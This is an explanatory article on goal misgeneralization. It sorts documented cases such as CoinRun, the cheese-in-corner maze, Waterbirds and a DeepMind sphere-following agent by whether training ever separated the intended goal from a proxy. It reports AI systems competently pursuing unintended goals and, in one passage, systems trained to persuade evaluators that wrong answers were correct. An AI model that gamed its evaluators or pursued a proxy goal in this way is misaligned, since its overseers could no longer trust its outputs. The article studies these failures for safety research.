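# Goal misgeneralization cases sorted by whether training contained counterexamples

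## What is goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In the standard example, designers reward a video-game agent for picking up a coin, which sits at the far end of every training level. When they move the coin after training, the agent still gets past obstacles and enemies, but it mostly runs by the coin and continues to the end of the level. The designers wrote the reward correctly, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent's later behaviour fits the second goal.

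The *intended goal* is the goal that the training reward is given for, and a *proxy goal* is a different goal that also earned high reward in training. Goal misgeneralization requires both goals and a new setting in which they lead to different behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning and CoinRun

Most of the well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (here, a program controlling a character) observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent may receive a reward, which is a number. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The agent's return is the total reward it collects, normally with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, for some factor γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the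 network so that actions leading to higher return become more likely. In the basic set-up, the agent's only information about the goal comes from the rewards.

Researchers often train an agent on a family of environments rather than a single one. A program generates *levels*, which are individual environments with their own layouts and objects. The training distribution determines how often each level appears in training, and the test distribution determines how often each appears afterwards. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

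The coin game is called CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles, some of them moving, stand in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin brings a fixed positive reward and nothing else brings any, so an agent that misses the coin gets a return of zero where a good player would have got the full amount. (The gap between the return an agent gets in a level and the best return possible there is its *regret*.)

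CoinRun's original test levels could not have exposed goal misgeneralization. They were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training levels, with the coin still at the far right, so an agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks the right-hand end would get the same score. Telling the two agents apart requires a different test distribution, which Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) created in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by putting the coin at a random but reachable spot.

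### The two standard definitions

For Koch and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward after a distribution shift because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective". The word "appears" reflects their use of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. An agent that acts at random has no goal in this sense, so its low reward does not count as goal misgeneralization.

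The 2022 revision of the paper, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a calculation using the "agents and devices" framework of Laurent Orseau and co-workers. The framework compares two explanations of a recorded run of behaviour, τ. Either an agent was pursuing some reward function from a list of candidates, which gives the run probability *p*agt(τ), or a device was mapping inputs to outputs without optimizing anything, which gives it probability *p*dev(τ). If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that τ came from an agent is *p*agt / (*p*agt + *p*dev). The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and this probability is high.

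Koch and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid maze, with one candidate reward function for each square the agent could reach. A policy that kept walking to where the goal had been in training scored 0.9999. A policy that had memorized a route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, scored about 0.07. But a policy that found the goal wherever it lay also scored 0.9999, so identifying the failure requires the reward condition as well as goal-directedness. They also acknowledge in the revision that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that a sensible list of candidate goals, with weights, is hard to produce. In practice, people judge most cases by watching the agent.

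The second definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), covers any learning system, including language models that never went through reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal when its behaviour in the test setting does not fit the intended goal but does fit some other goal, and the model is capable of the intended one. Provisionally, a model is "capable" if a small amount of tuning relative to learning the task from scratch, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would get it to do the task well.

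The second definition mainly adds a capability requirement. Suppose the test coin sat on a ledge that only a double jump could reach, and the agent, which had never learned to double-jump, ran to the end of the level. Under the first definition, this could still count as goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the behaviour is plainly directed at something. Under the second, it would be a failure of skill, because the agent could not have reached the coin. In the CoinRun test, the agent could already run and jump well enough to reach the coin, so its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization under both definitions.

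*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and stricter definition. The agent must be optimal for the training objective on every training distribution. On the new distributions, it must be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly by the original one. This definition is cleaner mathematically, but few real agents are optimal at anything, and requiring optimality on every training distribution affects which cases qualify.

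These definitions all describe behaviour, not what happens inside the network, so "pursues the wrong goal" is shorthand for "behaves as if it pursued the wrong goal". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises this as a limit on the known examples, since nobody could then show conclusively that the systems had learned a goal at all. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about what the examples imply for more advanced systems. It does not much affect whether training data could have distinguished two goals, which depends on the levels and the reward and can be settled without examining the network's internals.

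### Lost skills and wrong rewards

When a trained system fails in a new setting, it most often just stops working. Shah and colleagues show both this kind of failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot that knows the order is often there to follow. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down at test time, the agent shows a capability failure, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they leave the view alone and replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent shows goal misgeneralization, skilfully following the bot even though it keeps losing reward.

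The second outcome is worse. An agent that did nothing or wandered at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the skilled follower went well below zero. AI safety researchers single out this failure largely because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

It is debatable how sharply goal misgeneralization can be separated from capability failure. A model that navigates only partway towards the wrong thing is neither clearly stuck nor clearly goal-directed, and some researchers expected from the start that the two kinds of robustness would become harder to distinguish as models improved. The CoinRun agent and the upside-down one are clear cases because they are at opposite extremes.

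Goal misgeneralization also differs from training with a wrongly specified reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report gives the example of an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. The systems did what the feedback rewarded, which was the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two problems by whether the feedback is correct. In misspecification, which they call "specification gaming", it is incorrect, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct but consistent with more than one goal.

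The 2022 revision by Koch and colleagues suggests distinguishing goal misgeneralization from misspecification by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The behaviour scores well under misspecification but poorly under goal misgeneralization, as when an agent runs past the coin and gets nothing. This check is easy when a program computes the reward, but harder when the reward came from human raters, because someone has to work out what the raters would have said about a situation they never saw.

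Shah and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish between what the designers wish for, the "blueprint" they train with, and the objective that best describes the resulting behaviour. A gap between the first two is misspecification, or outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. The intended goal, as defined above, corresponds to the blueprint. Both gaps can occur at once if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes even that goal badly, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

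### Where the idea and the name came from

Informal discussions of goal misgeneralization predate the experiments and go back at least to 2016. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system loses its competence in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues something unintended. Much of the early discussion concerned *mesa-optimization*, the possibility that a trained network might itself carry out a search guided by its own objective. Goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization, since a network with no internal search can still reliably pursue an unintended goal.

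In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed producing the failure on purpose. Researchers would train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, then put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else and see whether it goes to the arrow or the end. Hubinger asked for an environment with many proxies that were indistinguishable, or barely distinguishable, from the reward during training, and worried that a demonstration might look trivial if the match was exact. A few days later Matthew Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, but keys are scarce in training, so an agent that grabs every key does well until keys become plentiful.

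Koch and colleagues built versions of both in 2021, alongside CoinRun. Their maze swapped the roles in Hubinger's sketch, making the object (a piece of cheese) the intended goal and the location (a corner) the proxy.

They called what they found an "objective robustness failure". The term came from Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which distinguished objective robustness from capability robustness, an agent's ability to keep performing well at whatever it appears to be pursuing when conditions change. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the 2022 revision adopted it, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and partly so that the field would not have two names for one thing.

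### When it can happen

Koch and colleagues think goal misgeneralization plausibly requires two conditions. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and there must be a proxy that "approximately tracks" the true reward in training but diverges from it at test.

The first condition, diverse training, is necessary because without it the agent has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal. This can seem odd, since people usually prescribe diversity as the cure for bad generalization. Cobbe and colleagues found that CoinRun agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably at 16,000. An agent that has memorized particular sequences of button presses will fail on a new level, but that is a capability failure. CoinRun has endless different layouts, with the coin at the far right in all of them.

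These conditions are easy to meet, because nearly every realistic task calls for diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. But they are not sufficient for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that meets both may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

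The second condition is ambiguous about how closely the learned goal must match the intended one in training, and writers interpret it differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes the two goals as "perfectly correlated" in training. Bengio and colleagues, discussing the same coin example, write "strongly correlated". Friedl and colleagues define an exact version, goal-environment ambiguity, in which two objectives have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a proxy goal lead to similar optimal behaviour in most training situations.

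If the proxy matches the intended goal perfectly in training (*complete correlation*), an agent that pursues the proxy flawlessly never loses any reward there, and more training on the same levels gives it no reason to change. If the match is strong but imperfect (*incomplete correlation*), training includes some *counterexamples*, situations in which the best behaviour for the proxy can score below the best possible for the intended goal. The question is then why these counterexamples were not enough to stop the agent from learning the proxy.

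The original experiments already differed in whether training contained counterexamples. Koch and colleagues say that CoinRun and their mazes have a perfect proxy for the reward, and that keys and chests is a different type of example. Read literally, the strict 2026 definition from Friedl and colleagues excludes some agents trained with counterexamples, because its first requirement is that the agent was optimal in training. An agent that follows the proxy in a rare counterexample and loses reward there fails this requirement, however confidently it pursues the wrong goal later. The looser account from Abdel Sadek and colleagues includes such an agent, on the grounds that real training has limited optimization power and often stops at a nearly optimal policy.

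## How can you tell whether training contained a counterexample?

You can tell whether training contained a counterexample by checking, for each training level, whether an agent could lose intended reward by pursuing the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give formal definitions for this check.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

In symbols, θ is a level, π is a policy, *R* is the intended goal and *R*′ is the proxy goal. Each goal is a rule for handing out rewards. V(π; θ, *R*) is the return that π earns on average in level θ when *R* determines the rewards, and Opt(*R*, θ) is the set of policies for which that return is as high as possible. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

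Opt(*R*′, θ) ⊆ Opt(*R*, θ),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

The definition of a counterexample adds a threshold, C, for how much lost reward matters. Opt_C(*R*, θ) is the larger set of policies whose return comes within C of the best possible. A level is *C-distinguishing* if

Opt(*R*′, θ) ⊄ Opt_C(*R*, θ),

that is, if some proxy-optimal policy loses more than C. When C is zero, any loss at all makes the level a counterexample, and every level falls into one class or the other. When C is larger, some levels belong to neither class, because pursuing the proxy there costs something but never more than C.

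A fraction α of training levels are C-distinguishing, compared with a larger fraction β of deployment levels. The worrying combination is an α close to zero and a β close to one, because the agent then rarely or never loses reward by following the proxy until deployment. Correlation is complete when α = 0 and incomplete when α is even slightly above zero.

This picture is simpler than most real training sets because it omits levels where following the proxy loses only a little reward. Keys and chests fits it only roughly, since collecting keys too eagerly can waste some time even in ordinary training levels. It therefore helps to set C to zero when deciding whether counterexamples exist, and to consider separately how much reward the proxy loses on them.

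### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the cheese maze on a 13-by-13 grid. Under the intended goal, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Under the proxy goal, it would get 1 the first time it reaches the top left corner. Rewards shrink slowly with delay (γ = 0.999), so shorter routes are slightly better. Unsuccessful episodes end after 128 steps.

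If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Every policy that is best for the proxy is therefore also best for the intended goal, which makes the level non-distinguishing.

If the cheese is instead 6 steps from the mouse, and the corner is 10 steps away in another direction, going straight to the cheese earns 0.999^5, or about 0.995. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there fully achieves the proxy goal but earns nothing, so the level is a large counterexample.

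A mouse that reaches the corner and then walks 12 steps to the cheese is as optimal under the proxy as one that stays in the corner, because the proxy gives no reward after the first visit. Its return on the intended goal is 0.999^21, or about 0.979, which is less than 0.02 below the best possible. If the corner were on a shortest route to the cheese, the mouse would lose nothing. This is why the full name of the definition is "possibly" C-distinguishing. It guarantees that some proxy-optimal policy does poorly on the intended goal, but the network may have learned a different policy.

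In an extreme case, walls cut off the corner but not the cheese. No policy can then earn any proxy reward, so every policy is optimal under the proxy, including one that fetches the cheese at once and one that never does. The level technically counts as a counterexample, but we can't predict what a corner-seeking network would do in it.

In the last maze, walls surround the cheese, so no policy can reach it. Every policy earns zero reward and is therefore optimal for the intended goal, including one that walks to the corner. The level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is not in the corner, and training on it does not discourage corner-seeking.

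This maze also shows why the definition is asymmetric. Standing still here is as good as any other policy for the intended goal but bad for the proxy, so the two goals have different sets of optimal policies. A symmetric test, which looked for any difference between those sets, would count the maze as separating the goals. The maze would also fail Friedl and colleagues' definition of exact ambiguity, which requires the two sets to match. Only the one-way definition tests whether an agent that follows the proxy can lose intended reward, which is what matters for goal misgeneralization.

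In practice, the cheese is also sometimes unreachable, because the level generator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for counterexamples makes each square a wall with 25% probability and does not check that a path exists. They count any level with the cheese away from the corner as a counterexample, so their stated α is a slight overestimate. They acknowledge this and note that the unreachable cases weaken the training signal just as a smaller α would.

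### Three meanings of "contained"

"Training contained a counterexample" could mean that the level generator was able to produce one, that it did produce one, or that the agent encountered one and lost reward there. Some of these can be true of an agent while others are false.

The generator is usually the easiest to check, because researchers publish its rules or code. The check should cover only the levels the generator could produce in training, which is a narrower set than the game allows. CoinRun allows a coin in the middle of a level, as the later tests showed, but the training generator had zero probability of placing one there. If the generator could not produce a counterexample, that also settles the other two questions, because the agent cannot encounter a level that is never generated.

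If the generator can produce counterexamples, whether a training set contains one is a matter of chance. With N independently drawn levels, each with probability α of being a counterexample, the expected number of counterexamples is αN. The chance of getting none is (1 − α)^N, or about e^(−αN) for small α. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the revised version of the 2021 paper. At that size, with an α of 0.00001, the expected number of counterexamples is one, and the chance of having none is about 37%. Two teams could run the same generator with different random seeds, and one could get a counterexample while the other trained under effectively complete correlation. A 95% chance of at least one counterexample would take about 300,000 levels.

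The number of levels therefore matters as much as α, the share of them that are counterexamples. The smallest non-zero α that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested was 0.00001. Their standard method generated a fresh batch of levels for each round of training, rather than using a fixed set of 100,000. With 256 parallel environments and 200 million steps in total, a run used roughly 6,100 batches, or 1.6 million levels. About 16 of these would have been counterexamples, and the chance that a run had none is well under one in a million.

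It is harder to tell whether a sampled counterexample affected the agent. In those runs, a counterexample would have come up about once every 390 batches, alongside 255 ordinary levels, and that level would not have been used again. Training on a fixed set, by contrast, returns to the same levels. With 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, each level gets about 2,000 steps on average, so a single counterexample could come up repeatedly.

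The agent's own behaviour also determines what it learns from a counterexample. A mouse that walks to an empty corner gets zero instead of the usual reward of nearly 1, and training makes the steps that took it there less likely. But the mouse can't learn from the zero alone that it should have gone to the cheese. Training can reinforce going to the cheese only if the mouse sometimes gets there, perhaps by accident. Even if the agent loses reward on every counterexample, training may change it little if counterexamples are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can ignore sufficiently rare counterexamples and still be nearly optimal.

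Sometimes training episodes end before the agent reaches the situation that would expose the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. Collecting an apple gives reward, colliding with a monster reduces reward, and a shield gives no reward itself but destroys a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the trained agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The layouts were the same, but the longer episodes included a later stage that training had nearly always cut off.

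Shah and colleagues observe that training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent was sometimes rewarded for apples and never for shields. But always preferring shields still did well over 25 steps, so the agent had little reward to gain by changing. Training data can therefore contain evidence against a proxy even when following the proxy loses little reward.

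To sort a case, it makes sense to look at the generator first, then estimate αN, and only then ask what the agent experienced. Correlation is complete if the generator cannot produce counterexamples, and incomplete if it can and training drew enough levels to make a counterexample nearly certain. When αN is around one or below, the class is in doubt, and the only way to know is to inspect the levels that were actually used. Whether the agent lost reward in those levels affects why it misgeneralized, but does not change the class.

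### Faces and birds

Image classification has the same division. Researchers call a feature a *spurious correlation* when it predicts the right label in the training images but isn't what the label describes. Two image datasets, HappyFaces and Waterbirds, illustrate the division.

Each labelled photograph in HappyFaces shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The correlation is complete, so a classifier that reads the word gives the same answer on every labelled photograph as one that looks at the face. Because the labels fit both goals, only the designers can say which is the proxy. Reading the word is a mistake if they wanted to detect emotions, but correct if they wanted to read text.

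HappyFaces also includes unlabelled images, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". These don't count as counterexamples because, without labels, neither way of classifying them scores better, so they don't penalize the proxy. In the maze with unreachable cheese, too, the conflict is visible but doesn't affect the score.

In Waterbirds, the correlation between bird type and background is strong but imperfect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the proxy is the background. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The remaining 5%, about 240 of the 4,795 photographs, are counterexamples, and only 56 of those are waterbirds on land.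 At test time each kind of bird appears on each background equally often, so α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. Deleting the 240 or so counterexamples from training would make the correlation complete.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a network given standard training labelled new photographs with 97.3% accuracy on average, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data. On the worst-scoring combination, accuracy was 60.0%. A classifier that used only the background would have got every mismatched photograph wrong, so the network had learned something about birds, but not enough to label every combination reliably.

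By the end of training, the network labelled all the training photographs correctly, including the mismatched ones, which were the counterexamples. It had seen these many times, and seems to have fitted them individually without learning to ignore backgrounds in general. When Sagawa and colleagues instead used a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, it got only 35.7% of the worst group right in training and 21.3% at test. So counterexamples can fail to correct a network either because it memorizes them or because it never gets them right. An agent's score on training counterexamples is not enough to show that it has learned the intended goal.

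### The verdict depends on the proxy

The main objection to sorting cases this way is that α depends on which proxy you name, and you can always find a proxy for which it is zero. Shah and colleagues describe features of the world that are "fixed" during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before COVID-19 for a user, Alice, who usually met friends in restaurants. The assistant is meant to arrange meetings where Alice prefers, but booking a restaurant would have worked just as well during training. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps booking restaurants even though Alice now wants video calls.

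For any situation that never occurs in training, we can define a proxy goal that reverses the intended goal in that situation and matches it everywhere else. No training level can distinguish the two. Since no training set includes every situation, the intended goal is always completely correlated with some proxy of this kind during training. On this view, incomplete correlation is only a sign that someone picked a convenient proxy.

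Whether training contained a counterexample depends on which proxy you are testing, as a toy example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant tries to learn Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. In the first, she took a direct night flight costing 7 units over a night flight with a stop costing 4 and a daytime flight with a stop costing 8. In the second, she again took a direct night flight, which cost more than either alternative. Both choices are counterexamples to the proxy "book the cheapest flight", but neither is a counterexample to "avoid stops, and otherwise prefer expensive flights at night". Alice in fact dislikes cost and night flights, but dislikes stops more. An assistant that learned the second proxy could match both her choices and then, given a new list, pick the flight she would like least.

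The agent's behavior at test time narrows down which proxy to check. If a mouse walks to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, the proxy to check is "go to the corner", and a counterexample would be a training maze with the cheese somewhere else. Other proxies that the mouse could have followed, but did not, are irrelevant.

An agent's behaviour may still fit more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues note that their CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right" as a description of its policy. The case would be sorted the same way under either proxy, because the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end in training, so there were no counterexamples to either. The choice of proxy affects the sorting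 only when training contained counterexamples to one and not the other.

For this reply to work, the proxy should be a general description that applies to new levels without listing particular training ones. Otherwise any memorized exception could be written into the proxy, and the objection would return. The Waterbirds network, for example, behaved well on every mismatched photograph in training and poorly on many new ones. Its goal could be described as "go by the background, except in these 240 photographs", which fits the training record better than "go by the background" alone, and relative to that proxy there were no counterexamples. Choosing a general description takes some judgement, as describing any goal does, but most of the documented cases have an obvious candidate.

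A more lasting limitation is that the method works best after a failure. Before deployment, developers don't know which proxy a system has learned, so they can check only the proxies they think of. In 2019, for example, few developers would have thought to check how a scheduling assistant would behave in a pandemic. Finding counterexamples to every proxy they think of is reassuring, but it cannot show that the training set is safe.

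### Experimental unidentifiability

The ambiguity that remains when training has no counterexamples has an older name, unidentifiability. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to work out an agent's reward function by watching it behave optimally. The flight assistant faces a simple version of this problem. More than one reward function will usually explain the observed behavior, and Amin and Singh separate two kinds of reasons for this.

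*Representational unidentifiability* covers ambiguities that no experiment can remove. If one reward function assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four states, and another assigns 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same behaviour is optimal for both in every possible environment, because the second is the first on a different scale. A constant reward also belongs here, because it makes all behaviour equally good and so can never be ruled out. Differences of scale do not matter for goal misgeneralization. A goal that assigned 20 to a coin instead of 10 would not be a proxy, because the same behaviour would be optimal in every level.

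*Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those observed so far. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that does not lengthen the trip. Moving the walls will show which explanation is right, whereas watching the agent for longer in the same maze will not. In one new layout, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

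Langosco and colleagues apply the idea to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when situations that separate the two goals appear only at test time. In the notation above, α is zero and β is not. The comparison is inexact because an observer in inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from behaviour, whereas training uses known rewards to produce behaviour. Incomplete correlation is a different problem, because the rewards then contain evidence against the proxy, even if the agent fails to learn from it.

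More data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's experiments on 10-by-10 mazes, with rewards between 0 and 10, the best result from any single maze left the estimated reward off by more than 5 at some square. When an experimenter could build any environment, the number of environments needed to recover the rewards to a given precision grew only with the logarithm of the number of states. That result assumes that the agent already behaves optimally and that the experimenter has complete control over its surroundings, neither of which is realistic for most AI systems. Still, it suggests that for a CoinRun agent, a few levels with the coin somewhere else could be more informative than another 100,000 with the coin at the end.

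## In which cases did the two goals never come apart in training?

In CoinRun, the original cheese maze, and the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres, no training situation required different behaviour for the intended goal and the proxy goal. The program that generated the training situations could not produce such a counterexample, so more training of the same kind would not have provided one. The maze experimenters restricted their levels on purpose, to see whether the agent would learn the wrong goal. CoinRun already had its coin at the end of every level when researchers began using it to study goal misgeneralization. The team behind the sphere-following agent was trying to build something else and noticed the problem in the finished agent.

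### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate their own levels. The agent saw the screen as pixels. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode.

When the coin is at the right-hand end of a level, the fastest way to the end is also the fastest way to the coin, so an agent that heads for the end loses no reward. The episode stops at the coin, so the two goals can't diverge later in the episode the way they did in the game with apples and shields.

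When the researchers moved the coin to random spots for the test, agents trained from different random seeds all tended to run past it.

A replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, shows that goal misgeneralization is hard to quantify. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as a comparison for their own remedy, ACE, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. But a baseline that picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, because anything that travels through a level from left to right will often bump into the coin.

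The trained agent therefore got the coin 3.63 percentage points more often than the baseline, or about 1,800 extra coins in 50,000 levels. If the baseline ran on as many levels as the agent, the gap is more than ten times its standard error, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain it. But this doesn't prove that the agent was seeking coins. The baseline doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava, and an agent that survives longer covers more of the level and has more chances to hit a coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly account for the whole difference.

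Skill can also make the agent miss coins. In one of their levels, the trained agent stayed on the left and would not approach some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. The 3.63 points therefore reflect several differences between a careful agent and a reckless one, and they don't measure how strongly coins attract the agent. They also come from a single trained agent, so we can't use the large number of test levels to estimate variation between training runs. There is better evidence about the agent's goal in a level where it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it.

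A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same skills that could not see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would hit a coin it could not see. Their standard agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this baseline, even though its training coins had all been at the end. Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. They averaged over 10 training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

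These two results don't quite agree, perhaps partly because the two goals were completely correlated in training. An agent that runs right earns full reward, and so does one that runs right but is slightly drawn to nearby coins. Nothing in training penalizes a mixture of the two goals, so different networks and algorithms could end up with different mixtures. "Ignores the coin" seems accurate for the agent that Shah and colleagues trained, but perhaps slightly too strong for the original one. Both get the same classification because it depends on where the coins were in training.

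### Coin, wall or rightward movement?

"Go to the end of the level" could mean moving right or seeking the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish these goals from each other and from reaching the coin by examining the trained system's actor and critic.

The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the future reward from the current situation. Training uses these estimates to make actions that turn out better than expected more likely. An error in the critic can therefore teach the actor to choose the wrong actions, so the critic was an obvious possible cause of the misgeneralization.

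To test the critic, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also measured how sensitive the estimates were to each part of the image, and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

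The critic's job is to predict reward, and in training, being close to the end of the level predicted reward extremely well. The critic never received an image of the end of a level without a coin, or of a coin halfway along, so it could ignore the coin without its predictions getting any worse. The result shows only that training left the same ambiguity for the critic as for the actor, and that the critic also learned to rely on the end of the level rather than the coin.

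But the actor and the critic resolved it differently. In the test with a passable end wall, described earlier, the actor always went through the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An actor following those estimates should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

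This disagreement did no harm during training because there was no space beyond the wall where it could show. The area beyond the wall was also new to the critic, so its lower estimates there might reflect an unfamiliar image more than a preference for walls. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the actor's behaviour. That behaviour also suggests that fixing the critic might not be enough, since the actor could still learn a different goal even if the critic predicted the intended reward correctly.

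Standard CoinRun contains no counterexample to either proxy, but a designer could add counterexamples to only one. Suppose half the training levels were mirrored, so the agent started at the right and the coin was against the left-hand wall. An agent that always moved right would fail in those levels, while one that sought the far wall would still get every coin. Making levels more varied removes a proxy only if an agent following that proxy fails in the new levels.

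### Cheese in the corner

Procgen's maze game normally puts the cheese at a random spot, so training on it would include many counterexamples to "go to the corner". Langosco and colleagues removed them by putting the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. The walls still varied, so the agent had to learn to navigate rather than memorize a route. When they tested the agent with the cheese placed at random again, it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

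Training contained no counterexamples. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form leaves exactly one route between any two squares. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse seeking either one must therefore take the same route. The algorithm also rules out mazes with unreachable cheese, a problem that complicated the classification of the later grid mazes. At test, a corner-seeking mouse can still get the cheese if it is on the way, just as a CoinRun agent can pick up a coin in passing.

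An agent has to move right to make any progress in CoinRun, so a habit of moving right might be little more than a by-product of learning to play. In a maze, the route to the upper right corner may begin by going down or left, and an agent that only moved up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The maze agent had to find a route to that corner through walls it had never seen, so it is more natural to describe the corner as its goal.

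Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same failure in their own version, where the cheese was in the top left corner during training. Agents trained without counterexamples earned little reward when the cheese was elsewhere. They might just have been lost, so the researchers also scored their test behaviour by the proxy goal of reaching the corner, and the agents did well. The failure therefore does not depend on Procgen's graphics or on one research group's code.

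*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. Going to the exact corner did not always lead to the cheese, so this network is not a case of complete correlation. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with a yellow line, where the goal could be either the line's colour or its shape, and this case does belong in the group because the two were completely correlated in training.

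### Following an expert

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes the DeepMind agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres. The team wanted an agent that could watch a demonstration, remember it and repeat it after the demonstrator had gone, which they call cultural transmission.

For each episode, the environment randomly picks a cycle as the hidden order of the spheres. The reverse order is also correct, so with five spheres a random guess at the cycle has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong sphere is as large as the reward for a right one, so copying someone who knows the order is much safer than guessing.

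In training, the agent could follow a scripted bot. The bot disappeared and reappeared during the episode, so the agent benefited from remembering the order. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, although a separate training signal encouraged its network to keep track of the bot by making it predict the bot's position.

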